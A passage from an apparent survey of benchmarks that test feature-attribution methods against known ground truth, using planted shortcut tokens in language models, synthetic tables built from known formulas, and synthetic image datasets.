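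These rankings come from a single training run for each model. The experiment also lacks a control model that has learned to ignore the special tokens, so the gradient's L2 norm could have high precision partly because it tends to highlight unusual tokens.

### Why averaging the gradient fails

The gradient for a token has one component for each of the $d$ numbers in its embedding, and $d=768$ for the version of BERT in this experiment. Someone who wants one score per token has to combine the components. Two ways of doing this are

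$$\|g\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d}g_j^2},\qquad \bar g=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}g_j.$$

The norm measures how strongly the output responds to changes in the embedding, whatever their direction. The mean measures only the response to adding the same amount to every component, and there's no reason for this direction to have any meaning in an embedding. If a shortcut token has the gradient $(3,-3,2,-2)$ and an ordinary word has $(0.1,0.1,0.1,0.1)$, the norms are 5.1 and 0.2, but the means are 0 and 0.1, so averaging ranks the ordinary word above the shortcut.

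The components rarely cancel exactly. A shortcut token has large components, so their sum is often large too, but its sign is more or less random. The token therefore ranks near the top about half the time and near the bottom otherwise. In a text of $L$ tokens, a reader would have to go down about $L/2$ places on average to find one such token and about $3L/4$ to find two, because both are near the top only a quarter of the time. The second distance is 1.5 times the first, compared with 1.33 times in a random ranking.

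The results for BERT on IMDB fit this explanation. The average depth was 132 to 134 for one token and 203 to 206 for two, a ratio of about 1.5. Precision was around 0.4, also close to one half. Bastings and colleagues blame this choice of score for the poor results in an earlier paper by Pezeshkpour and others. The methods in that paper found single-token shortcuts in SST2 only 12% to 13% of the time.

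### Labels carried by "a" and "the"

Zhou and colleagues plant a shortcut using ordinary words. They give beer reviews random labels, then change every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A model that gets more than 97% of the labels right must be using the articles.

The first test was of attention, which many networks have built in and people often read as an attribution. An LSTM that reads in both directions produces a vector $h_i$ for each word, and attention combines these vectors into a weighted average $\sum_i a_i h_i$, where the weights $a_i$ add up to 1. In the first model, articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%.

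In two further datasets, only the articles in one half of the review carried the label. All the articles in the other half were also "a" or "the", but chosen at random. Each cell gives the average share of attention, followed by the share of words:

| Where the articles carry the label | Informative articles | Uninformative articles | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 10.3% (7.9%) | – | 89.7% (92.1%) |
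| First half | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) | 78.2% (92.1%) |
| Second half | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) | 75.4% (92.1%) |

The runs included in the first-half average differed widely. In one run, the model's attention was almost exclusively on the informative articles, but this pattern did not persist when Zhou and colleagues retrained the model. In the second-half dataset, uninformative articles received slightly more attention than informative ones.

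Zhou and colleagues expected informative articles to get nearly all the attention, which may be too much to expect. The LSTM mixes each word with its neighbours before the attention step, so the vector for "beer" can encode that "the" came before it. The attention weights may correctly show which vectors the model combines, but they don't show which words it depends on, so they are a poor guide for debugging.

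In a rationale model, one part of the network explicitly selects some words, and another part makes the prediction from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues tested a version trained by reinforcement learning and one that replaces the yes-or-no selection with a smooth approximation during training. They set target selection rates between 7% and 15% of the words. Both versions selected articles almost perfectly, except that at the lowest rate the second version mostly chose the first few words of each review.

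Rationale models did worse when half of the articles were uninformative. They still selected almost only articles, but they included uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially with reinforcement learning. The second part of the network can ignore a useless word, so including one doesn't reduce accuracy. A reader can't tell which of the selected words affected the prediction.

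### Actor names in GPT-2

In the experiments above, the shortcut completely determines the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted weaker shortcuts. They replaced actors' names in short extracts from IMDB reviews so that one name appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. They then trained GPT-2, a 2019 language model that predicts the next token, to answer "A" for a negative review and "B" for a positive one. Like most current chatbots, GPT-2 is a decoder model, in which each token can draw only on the tokens before it.

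When the names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews, or about 72, GPT-2 classified 84% of positive test reviews correctly with the original names, but only 54% after Eshuijs and colleagues inserted the negative actor's name. Inserting the positive actor's name reduced accuracy on negative reviews from 70% to 33%. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review in which the actor contradicted the sentiment.

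Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to trace the effect. They ran the model on a positive review with the negative actor, then on the same review with a neutral name, and stored the internal activations from the second run. They then repeated the first run, replacing one component's activation with the stored one. If this substantially changed the gap between the scores for "A" and "B", that component helped carry the effect of the name.

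A few attention heads in the last layers mattered most. An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to a later one, and these heads copied information from the name to the final position, where the model gives its answer. They depended mainly on the first feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately and may add what the model has learned about the name. To test this pathway, Eshuijs and colleagues transferred only its activations from a run with the negative actor to a run with a random name. This reproduced a little over half of the actor's effect on positive reviews and 69% of its effect on negative ones.

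They turned this finding into an attribution method, head-based token attribution (HTA). Let $\mathrm{LD}(z)$ be the amount by which an internal vector $z$ favours "A" over "B". HTA first selects the set $\mathcal H$ of heads whose output has a large LD at the final position $T$. The score of token $i$ is then

$$\mathrm{HTA}_i=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal H}A^{l,h}_{T,i}\;\mathrm{LD}\big(x_i^{l-1}W^{l,h}_{VO}\big).$$

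Here $x_i^{l-1}$ is the token's vector just before layer $l$, and the matrix $W^{l,h}_{VO}$ converts it into what head $h$ would copy. $A^{l,h}_{T,i}$ is the attention from the final position to the token. A token therefore gets a high score if it contains evidence for one of the labels and the head attends to it.

To compare methods, Eshuijs and colleagues took 1,000 positive reviews, inserted either the negative actor or a random name, and measured how well each method's score for the name separated the two cases. The random name is a control, so a method that highlights every name would fail. HTA and LIME separated the cases about equally well by AUROC, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the two sets of scores, which makes it easier to choose a threshold. It also needs only one pass through the network, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

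HTA had an advantage here because its designers had studied the same kind of shortcut in the same model. HTA can mislead when a model uses context properly. By the last layers, the vector at a full stop may summarise the whole sentence, and HTA would then credit the full stop. Similarly, it gives "10" a higher score than "4" in the rating "4/10", because the sentiment is clear only after both numbers.

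Switching off the selected heads reduced the average accuracy loss caused by a contradictory actor from 30 percentage points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than 1 point. This independently confirms that the heads carry the shortcut, but it doesn't test the score that HTA gives to each token.

### Gendered sentences

Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) built *GECOBench* by changing existing words instead of inserting new ones. They rewrote 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books in male, female and non-binary forms, and trained models to tell the forms apart. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his Uncle". In a harder version, only the words that refer to the subject change, so "Aunt" stays the same.

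The rest of the sentence is the same in all three forms, so the altered words are the data-generating ground truth. Wilming and colleagues scored eight attribution methods by attribution share. Integrated gradients did best on BERT, followed by LIME and Gradient SHAP. None of them matched the covariance between each word and the label, which doesn't use the model.

This seems to conflict with the poor results for integrated gradients on BERT in the shortcut experiments, but the benchmarks use different measures and ground truths. If BERT has learned from other texts to associate "kitchen" with women, "kitchen" may influence its prediction even though the word does not predict the label in this dataset. A faithful method should then highlight "kitchen", but the benchmark would count that as an error.

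Wilming and colleagues found some evidence of such associations. Retraining or fine-tuning BERT's embeddings improved the attribution scores compared with models of similar accuracy, and most methods did much better on a small attention model trained only on the gendered sentences. They think the difference comes from gender bias left over from pre-training. However, the small model is also much simpler, which could make it easier to explain. Swapping "kitchen" for a neutral word and checking whether the output changes would show whether BERT uses the word.

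### Larger decoder models

Experimenters can plant the signal in a large decoder model's prompt. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of examples that fit two rules, plus one that fits only the correct rule. If "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", the rule could be to add two letters or to double the number. An example in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv" shows that the rule is to add two. An attribution method passes the test if it gives this example one of the two highest total scores.

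One study tested six Llama-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, after fine-tuning them on the tasks. Erasing each example in turn and measuring the effect generally worked best. Among the gradient methods, the plain gradient norm usually did best and integrated gradients worst, as with BERT. Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, so a method that works on a small model may not work on a larger one.

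Even erasure often missed the decisive example, but this may be a flaw in the benchmark. Without that example, Gemma-2-2B was still biased toward one rule in most of the tasks. In a task where the rule was to pick either the letter in a certain position or the odd one out, it got 98% right when position was the correct rule and 0.5% when it wasn't. When the model is already biased toward the correct rule, it may not need the decisive example, so a low score for the example could be faithful. Erasure ranked the example in the top two only 58% of the time in the letter task, compared with 93% in the task of adding or doubling, where the bias was weaker. But erasure also did poorly in another task where the bias was fairly weak.

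Grammar can also provide the known answer. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-3 choose between two forms of a verb and measures how much of the attribution falls on the verb's subject. The sentences are natural, unlike those with planted tokens, but it is less certain that the model relies on the subject, because it could get the right answer from another noun that matches the subject in number.

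Work from 2026 mostly returns to deletion tests. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the highest-scoring tokens with zeros in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, and *DMDIntel* (2026) replaces them with blank spaces. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes whole sentences and finds that this has limited effect, because a model can often write plausible text from memory. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that a method can do better on some of these tests just because its scores leave more of the input in place.

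There is therefore little evidence from planted words for current language models. A limited search found no 2026 experiment that trains a current decoder model to rely on a planted word and then checks whether attribution methods find it. The closest results are for GPT-2 and for the decisive examples in prompts, and those experiments all use models from 2024 or earlier.

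## Synthetic tables with a known formula

In a synthetic table, the experimenter draws every row from a known probability distribution and computes the label with a known formula, and can therefore often calculate the exact score each feature should receive in each row. With a planted word or watermark, the experimenter knows where the high scores should fall but not how high each one should be.

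Conditional Shapley values, for instance, need the expected output given every subset of the features, and a table with 20 columns has about a million subsets. A real dataset has few rows, if any, that match a given row on ten columns at once, so researchers can only estimate these expectations. If the features are jointly normal, the distribution of the missing features $A$ given the known ones $B$ is also normal, with mean and covariance

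$$\mu_A+\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}(x_B-\mu_B),\qquad \Sigma_{AA}-\Sigma_{AB}\Sigma_{BB}^{-1}\Sigma_{BA}.$$

### How correlation changes the exact answer

Suppose a lender scores applicants by $f(x)=2x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ is income and $x_2$ is savings, both in standard deviations from the average. An applicant with $x_1=1$ and $x_2=2$ scores 4.

If income and savings are independent, knowing either one alone gives an expected score of 2. Each feature adds 2 whether it is revealed first or second, so each has a Shapley value of 2.

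With a correlation of 0.8, expected savings are 0.8 when income is 1, so the expected score given income is 2.8. Expected income is 1.6 when savings are 2, so the expected score given savings is 5.2. Income therefore adds 2.8 if it comes first. If it comes second, it adds $4-5.2=-1.2$, which is negative because the actual income of 1 is below the expected 1.6. Income gets the average of the two, 0.8, and savings get the remaining 3.2.

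| Shapley values | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation 0, either kind | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation 0.8, interventional | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation 0.8, conditional | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Both answers for the correlated features are exact, so a benchmark's designer must choose between them before grading any method. Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, implemented both in the XAI-Bench library and used conditional values as the main definition. The library generates features from normal distributions, mixtures of normals or discrete distributions, and labels from linear, piecewise or other nonlinear formulas. Users can set the correlation between features.

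One experiment used a neural network trained on data from a nonlinear additive formula, with a correlation of 0.5 between features. Attribution scores were compared with the true Shapley values and evaluated with two measures that need less computation. The first hides each feature in turn and correlates the change in output with the scores. The second, monotonicity, adds features in order of their scores and checks whether the resulting changes in output are also in order of size.

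| Method | Correlation with true Shapley values | Hiding one feature | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.550 |
| SHAP | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.537 |
| LIME | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.517 |
| MAPLE | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.543 |
| breakDown | −0.13 | 0.11 | 0.562 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.525 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP designed for dependent features, so it had an advantage when the correct answer was the conditional one. For the lender's applicant, a method that assumes independence would return 2 and 2, which matches the lender's formula but not the conditional answer. Monotonicity hardly distinguishes the methods. breakDown did best on it, but was only 0.037 above random scores and had the worst correlation with the Shapley values.

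Most methods did worse as the correlation between features rose. LIME's score on the test that hides one feature fell by as much as 90% at a correlation of 0.99. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because at that correlation the other features predict the hidden one almost perfectly, so hiding it barely changes the output. The correct answer changes with the correlation even if the model's formula stays the same.

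The library can also imitate real data. Liu and colleagues generated a table with the same correlations as a wine dataset with 11 features, and labelled it using a nearest-neighbour model fitted to the real data. SHAPR had the highest correlation with the Shapley values (0.945) but scored lowest on ROAR, below even random attributions. This is further evidence that removing features and retraining can give a misleading ranking.

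### Features that matter only in some rows

A formula can also use different features in different rows. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, built four datasets that later researchers have often reused. Most have ten independent, normally distributed features, and the probability of a positive label is proportional to $e^{g(x)}$:

| Data | $g(x)$ | Features in the formula |
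|---|---|---|
| XOR | $x_1x_2$ | 1 and 2 |
| Orange skin | $x_1^2+x_2^2+x_3^2+x_4^2-4$ | 1 to 4 |
| Additive | $-100\sin(2x_1)+2\lvert x_2\rvert+x_3+e^{-x_4}$ | 1 to 4 |
| Switch | One of the two formulas above, chosen by $x_1$ | 1 and either 2 to 5 or 6 to 9 |

In the switch data, $x_1$ comes from one of two normal distributions, centred at 3 and −3. The paper is inconsistent about which distribution goes with features 2 to 5, so anyone who reuses the data should check the code.

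The experiment compared a new method, L2X, with the gradient, gradient times input, DeepLIFT, Kernel SHAP and LIME, using a network trained on each dataset. L2X trains a second network to select the few features that carry the most information about the model's output. Each method was scored by the median rank it gave to the features in the formula. L2X did best on the additive and switch data, and tied with DeepLIFT and SHAP on XOR. Every method was close to perfect on the orange skin data.

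The median rank does not show an important error. Suppose a method ranks features 2 to 5 in the top four places but puts the switch, feature 1, last. The median rank is 3, the same as for a perfect ranking. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) found that L2X selected the switch 24%, 31% and 62% of the time on three datasets of this kind. L2X can leave out the switch because its choice between features 2 to 5 and 6 to 9 already reveals which formula applies.

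Chen, Song and colleagues inferred from the error rate that their networks had learned the right features, but this inference is risky with these formulas. If the other class has a weight of 1, the XOR labels are so noisy that even a perfect model is right only about 63% of the time. In the additive formula as printed, the sine term is so large that the other three features change the more likely label in only about 1% of rows. A network could ignore those three features and lose almost no accuracy. A faithful attribution method would then rank them low and be marked wrong.

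Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, also vary which features matter from row to row. Their generator puts the rows in well-separated clusters, each with its own random weights and a mask that selects each feature with 25% probability. They argue that the most accurate model possible must use the selected features in each cluster. But a model also has to recognise which cluster a row is in, and the features that reveal this may be outside the mask. As with the switch, whether these features deserve credit depends on whether the explanation compares a row with others in its cluster or with the whole dataset.

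The published comparison does not test this ground truth. It uses logistic regression, which has one set of weights for all clusters, and takes the model's coefficients as the correct answer. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all matched the coefficients perfectly on the synthetic data. This match was guaranteed because the gradient of a logistic regression is proportional to its coefficients, and integrated gradients was run without the step that multiplies by the input.

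On a dataset of home-equity loans, SHAP's rank correlation with the coefficients was only 0.29. But SHAP estimates contributions rather than coefficients, and the two can differ. For example, the lender's coefficients are 2 and 1, while the applicant's contributions are 2 and 2.

### When the model learns a different formula

As with graphs, a model may learn a different rule from the one that produced the labels. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it can still be very accurate if the features it uses are correlated with those in the formula. Test error may therefore be a poor guide to which rule the model learned. In the lender example, if income and savings have a correlation of 0.99, a model that predicts $3x_1$ and ignores savings still explains 99.8% of the variance in $2x_1+x_2$. With independent features it would explain only 60%. For linear models with independent, standardised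 features, the unexplained variance is $\sum_i(\beta_i-b_i)^2$, where $\beta_i$ are the true coefficients and $b_i$ the model's, so a small error guarantees similar coefficients.

A climate benchmark shows the effect in a large network. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each, using correlations from real observations. The output is a sum of separate functions of the points:

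$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}),\qquad C_i(0)=0.$$

Each function $C_i$ is piecewise linear with random slopes, and neighbouring points have similar functions. If the baseline is zero (the normal temperature), the true contribution of point $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$.

The network explained just over 99% of the variance in 100,000 test maps, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic version of LRP had average correlations of about 0.8 with the true contributions. The gradient and SmoothGrad had correlations close to zero, although both got perfect scores in OpenXAI, where the correct attributions were the coefficients. A version of LRP that uses only positive signals gave every point the sign of the overall prediction, so it marked the Atlantic as raising the output when the Atlantic was lowering it.

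The best methods reach a correlation of 0.8 rather than 1 mainly because the network differs from the formula. Occluding point $i$ in the formula changes the output by $C_i(x_i)-C_i(0)$, which is the true contribution, so occlusion would have a correlation of 1 if the network had learned $F$ exactly. Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that perfect agreement is impossible because the network only approximates the formula. Neighbouring temperatures are correlated, so the network can shift contributions between neighbours with little effect on its predictions. A network can therefore explain 99% of the variance without the formula being a precise ground truth for it, though the benchmark can still expose large failures such as attributions with the wrong sign.

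*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a follow-up with convolutional networks, also relies on test accuracy of just over 99% to justify the comparison. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) shows a small network whose decision boundary does not match the importance scores used to generate its data.

In its Shapley test, XAI-Bench takes the feature distribution from the generator but the outputs from the trained model, so the correct Shapley values describe what the model computes. For complicated models, the only approximation is averaging over a finite number of samples.

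### Explaining the formula itself

The experimenter can also explain the formula directly, by writing it into a network's weights, as AttributionLab does for images. *XAI-Units* does this for tables, with a separate network for each behaviour that might cause trouble. It also trains ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. This table gives the mean squared error of the attributions on four of the tests, first for the hand-set network and then for the trained one:

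| Method | Cancelling features | Interacting features | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.175, 0.061 | 0.000, 0.089 | 0.000, 0.351 | 0.000, 0.045 |
| Gradient times input | 0.175, 0.108 | 0.000, 0.124 | 11.899, 0.953 | 0.094, 0.066 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.175, 0.060 | 0.000, 0.084 | 0.000, 0.345 | 0.000, 0.044 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.470, 0.574 | 0.128, 0.131 | 0.000, 0.301 | 0.355, 0.187 |
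| Shapley value sampling | 0.055, 0.068 | 0.073, 0.074 | 0.000, 0.218 | 0.010, 0.045 |
| LIME | 0.179, 0.253 | 0.099, 0.104 | 0.000, 0.247 | 0.064, 0.072 |

For a plain weighted sum, all of these methods had zero error on the hand-set network. When one feature cancels another, the hand-set network's hidden unit goes to zero, so the gradient methods give both features a score of zero. The gradient methods did better on the trained network, perhaps because it spreads the cancellation over many units. In cases with meaningful zeros, such as a heart rate of zero, gradient times input gives the most important reading a score of zero because it multiplies by the reading itself.

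Shapley value sampling's errors on interacting features may not be real errors. In this test, a category such as "old" or "young" changes the weight of a number such as salary. Shapley values split the interaction's effect between the two features, whereas the benchmark seems to assign it all to the number. Kernel SHAP's large error on AND is more likely to be real, because Kernel SHAP estimates the same values as Shapley value sampling. The paper attributes the error to Kernel SHAP's linear surrogate model, but that regression gives exact Shapley values if it covers every subset of features, so too few samples are a more likely cause.

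The benchmark also exposed a discrepancy in Captum, a popular library of attribution methods. In one hand-set classifier, some features add the same amount to every class's raw score, so they can't affect the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's DeepLIFT gave them so much credit that its average error was 62.9. DeepLIFT's designers recommend a normalisation step when explaining raw scores, but Captum applied it when explaining probabilities. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On the trained network the error was only 0.002, so a test on trained networks alone would probably have missed the fault.

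*XAI-Units* also includes a planted-word test for a decoder language model, Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On the version that gave this response most reliably, removing one token at a time put 100% of the attribution on the trigger, compared with 67% for Shapley value sampling, 37% for LIME, 14% for Kernel SHAP and 4% for integrated gradients. On a less reliable version, no method exceeded 8%, but that model may have been responding to other words too.

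### Tabular benchmarks from 2026

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* still lists ground truth that does not depend on the model as one of the two main limitations of tabular benchmarks. The other is that some benchmarks work only for particular explanation techniques.

*AGOP-IxG* (2026) tries to reduce the mismatch by scoring only the rows that its network classifies correctly, which make up 84% to 92% of the test set. Its tables have 20 features and three classes. In the linear version, the label is the class with the highest weighted sum of the first five features, plus noise, and the correct attribution comes from the weights of one class.

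A correct classification doesn't show that the network has learned those weights. If a feature has a weight of 1.5 for all three classes, it raises or lowers every score equally and can't affect the label. A network trained on the labels doesn't need the feature to predict them, but the benchmark would still count it as important. Using the differences between the classes' weights instead would fix this.

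*CAS* (2026) compares Shapley values computed from a known formula with those from a random forest fitted to the data. The formula gives a person's outcome under any combination of three treatments, including interactions between pairs. In the version with moderate interactions, for someone whose six background measurements are all zero, the treatments separately add 1, 0.35 and 0.55 to the outcome. Receiving the first two together adds a further 0.9, and receiving the last two together subtracts 0.75. Splitting each interaction equally between its two treatments gives Shapley values of 1.45, 0.425 and 0.175. With only eight combinations of treatments, both sets of values can be computed without sampling, so any difference comes from what the forest has learned.

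## Signals that are spread out, combined or absent

A saliency map has one score per pixel, so it works best when a model relies on something in a particular place, such as a timestamp. But a model can also depend on the overall lightness of a scan, on whether two marks match, or on a mark being missing. In these cases the map can give the reader the wrong idea of what the model does, even if every score is calculated correctly.

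### Properties of the whole image

Suppose a model outputs the average brightness of an image. For a four-pixel image with brightnesses of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 0.3. Integrated gradients with a black baseline divides this output in proportion to brightness, so the first pixel gets 75% of the attribution. Brightening any of the four pixels by the same amount would change the output equally, but a reader would probably conclude from the attribution that the model depends on something specific to the first pixel. If the input were a photograph, this model's attribution map would be a copy of it.

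Blur is similar. A model could measure sharpness by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Its map would highlight the outlines of whatever is in the picture, much like the map of a network that recognises shapes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as a general limit of attribution methods, which show which parts of an input affect a model's output but leave people to guess what the model detects there.

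Localisation measures don't help with properties that affect the whole image. If a manipulation changes every pixel, its effective region is the entire image, so every map has an attribution share of 100%. One solution is to give the property a feature of its own, as in the lightness experiment with animals and vehicles.

### Rules that combine features

Let two features each be $+1$ or $-1$, and compare the models

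$$f(x)=x_1x_2,\qquad g(x)=\tfrac12(x_1+x_2).$$

The first model, $f$, is an XOR rule, because its output depends only on whether the signs of the two features match. For the input $(1,1)$, both $f$ and the second model, $g$, output 1. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature a score of 0.5 in both models, so the two maps are identical. Yet the rules are very different, since flipping both signs leaves the output of $f$ at 1 and changes that of $g$ to $-1$.

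*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) tested how well attribution methods work for such rules. Its benchmark, SMERF, uses black images of 64 × 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. Any of these can be missing, so there are 12 combinations.

The networks were trained on seven labelling rules. In the two simple rules, the label depends only on the large box or only on the letter. Of the five complex rules, one requires both boxes. In the other four, one box determines whether the label depends on the letter or on the other box.

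Kim and colleagues checked that each network had learned its rule by testing it on new images of every combination the rule covers. Many combinations differ in only one object, so comparing them shows which objects change the prediction. Accuracy was 100% on every combination for the simple rules and at least 90% for the complex ones. This is stronger evidence than high overall accuracy, which could hide errors on a rare combination.

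They then measured the share of attribution on the relevant and irrelevant objects, and counted a relevant share above 50% as a success. For the simple rules, most methods passed on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and Guided Backprop did not. Adding an irrelevant object to the image drew attribution away from the relevant one, even though the rule stayed the same.

Every method's relevant share fell under the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached 50% on average, and Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP fell further. Only one version of LRP passed on every combination of objects that Kim and colleagues used to judge success, and it did so only for the rule requiring both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a developer could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

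The worst cases were often images with the large box and the letter B, under a rule that uses the letter only when the large box is missing. The small box is also missing, so the label is 0. Kim and colleagues expect all of the attribution to fall on the large box, but most methods put more on the letter. Some attribution on the letter is defensible, because the letter would determine the label if the large box were removed. Let $v_0$ be the network's output for a blank image, which the rule leaves undefined. The exact Shapley values are

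$$\phi_{\text{box}}=-\tfrac12(1+v_0),\qquad \phi_{\text{letter}}=\tfrac12(1-v_0).$$

The letter's share of the absolute attribution is therefore $(1-v_0)/2$, which is at most half if the output is between 0 and 1. The expected answer is too strict, but methods that favoured the letter failed by this standard as well.

The networks for the complex rules were also larger, because the smaller design could not learn those rules. Scores also fell with AlexNet and VGG16, two standard image networks, so the difference in size probably doesn't explain the drop. Adversarial training improved the gradient and SmoothGrad on simple rules, but every method still did worse on complex ones. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result was far below 50% even for simple rules.

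### Tetrominoes in noise

SMERF's objects are easy to see. *XAI-TRIS*, by Benedict Clark, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe, hides its shapes in noise. The shapes are tetrominoes, which consist of four square blocks, arranged here as a T or an L. Each dataset has 40,000 greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels, and the signal takes one of four forms:

| Signal | How the shapes determine the class |
|---|---|
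| Linear | A T in the upper left or an L in the lower right, added to the background |
| Multiplicative | The same shapes and places, but each shape scales the background instead of adding to it |
| Moving | A T or an L, shifted and rotated at random |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each lighter or darker than the background; the class depends on whether they match |

The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels beside a shape can act as suppressors. The benchmark counts attribution to those pixels as an error.

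The experiment applied 16 attribution methods to a linear model (used only for the linear signal), a fully connected network and a small convolutional network. It also scored four maps that don't depend on the model: two edge filters, random noise and the image itself. No attribution method was best in every case, and networks with similar accuracy could produce very different maps.

On smoothed backgrounds, the Laplace filter, which detects edges, beat nearly all the attribution methods for both the moving and the XOR signals. For the fully connected network with moving shapes, it had the best earth mover's score of any map. The filter probably did well because smoothed noise has few sharp changes, so the edges in the image belong mostly to the shapes. A high score on these images is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the network uses.

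Most methods scored lower on smoothed noise than on independent noise, which the paper attributes to suppressors. Part of the drop may come from differences in signal strength, which was set separately for each background to keep the networks accurate. The moving shapes were fainter on smoothed noise, with a signal weight of 0.375 compared with 0.575 on independent noise. The XOR signal allows a fairer comparison because its weight was 0.1 on both backgrounds.

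PatternNet and PatternAttribution, the two neural-network extensions of the pattern, did best on the XOR signal but worse when the shapes moved. Both shapes are always in the same places in the XOR images, so a fixed map of those places would get a perfect score, but none of the four controls is such a map.

No single pixel in the XOR images is associated with the label, as in the earlier example of a label that is the product of two signs. The benchmark can count the shapes as important only because of how the data were made. A map that highlights both shapes gets a perfect score, even though it doesn't show that the class depends on whether they match.

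### Decisions based on something missing

Suppose a network's "healthy" score is 1 if an X-ray has no timestamp in its corner and 0 if it has one. Without the timestamp, the corner is black and matches a black baseline, so integrated gradients gives it a score of zero. The scores for the whole image also add up to zero, because the network outputs 1 for both the X-ray and the all-black baseline. The map is blank even though the decision depends entirely on the corner.

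Methods often detected a watermark's presence better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because the network predicts the negative class unless it detects the watermark. Methods such as LIME have a further difficulty, because they can easily cover a watermark but are very unlikely to create one. Random black and white pixels would reproduce a 50-pixel black and white pattern about once in $10^{15}$ tries.

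The result therefore depends on what replaces the covered pixels. If half the training images have the timestamp, and a method fills the corner with the same corner from random training images, the average "healthy" score falls from 1 to 0.5, so the corner correctly gets a score of 0.5. This works only if the method replaces the corner as a unit, since pixels drawn from different images wouldn't form a timestamp.

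Measuring such attributions also requires the joint effective region, because a clean image's own effective region is empty, so even a perfect map would have a share of zero.

A low share on clean images is weaker evidence of failure than a low share on marked ones. If the network predicts the negative class by default, every pixel's score may be close to zero. Attribution share divides by the total attribution, so the percentage can look meaningful even when the map is nearly blank. Experimenters should therefore report the total alongside the share.

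### Explaining an absent feature

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, propose finding features whose absence affects a network by looking at images that contain them. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given image if adding the concept lowers the neuron's activation. To find such concepts for a class, they compute that class's map on images from other classes and look for negative scores, a method they call non-target attribution. For the X-ray network, this means explaining the "healthy" score on an image with the timestamp, where the corner should get a negative score.

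In one test, a small network learned to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. On images without one, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels for the "no green" output. These pixels kept the output positive but carried no information about the class. On images with a green pixel, the map for the same output gave that pixel a negative score.

Non-target attribution requires signed attribution scores, and it adds little when a two-class network outputs only probabilities. The two probabilities add up to 1, so with integrated gradients or Shapley values, each class's map is the other's with the signs reversed. Non-target attribution is more useful when the network outputs a separate raw score for each class, because a cue can lower one class's score without raising the other's.

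Hesse and colleagues also looked for encoded absences in networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch, 2.68 with a random patch and 0.94 with a patch chosen because it activated the channel least. The figures for ResNet-50 were 0.18, 0.16 and 0.03. Random patches lowered the activation only slightly, so pasting something in doesn't explain most of the drop. But the definition of an encoded absence is so broad that almost any neuron with a negative input weight could meet it for some concept. The experiment shows that suppression is common, but not how often it determines the predicted class.

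An experiment on skin lesions gives more direct evidence that ordinary maps can miss reliance on absence. In the training data, all of the benign images and none of the malignant ones had a coloured patch. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to keep attribution for the correct class off the patch. On images where only malignant lesions had a patch, the patch received 13% of the attribution, compared with 47% without this training. Yet adding a patch to malignant images reduced accuracy on them from 88% to 17%, because the network was still treating the lack of a patch as a sign of malignancy.

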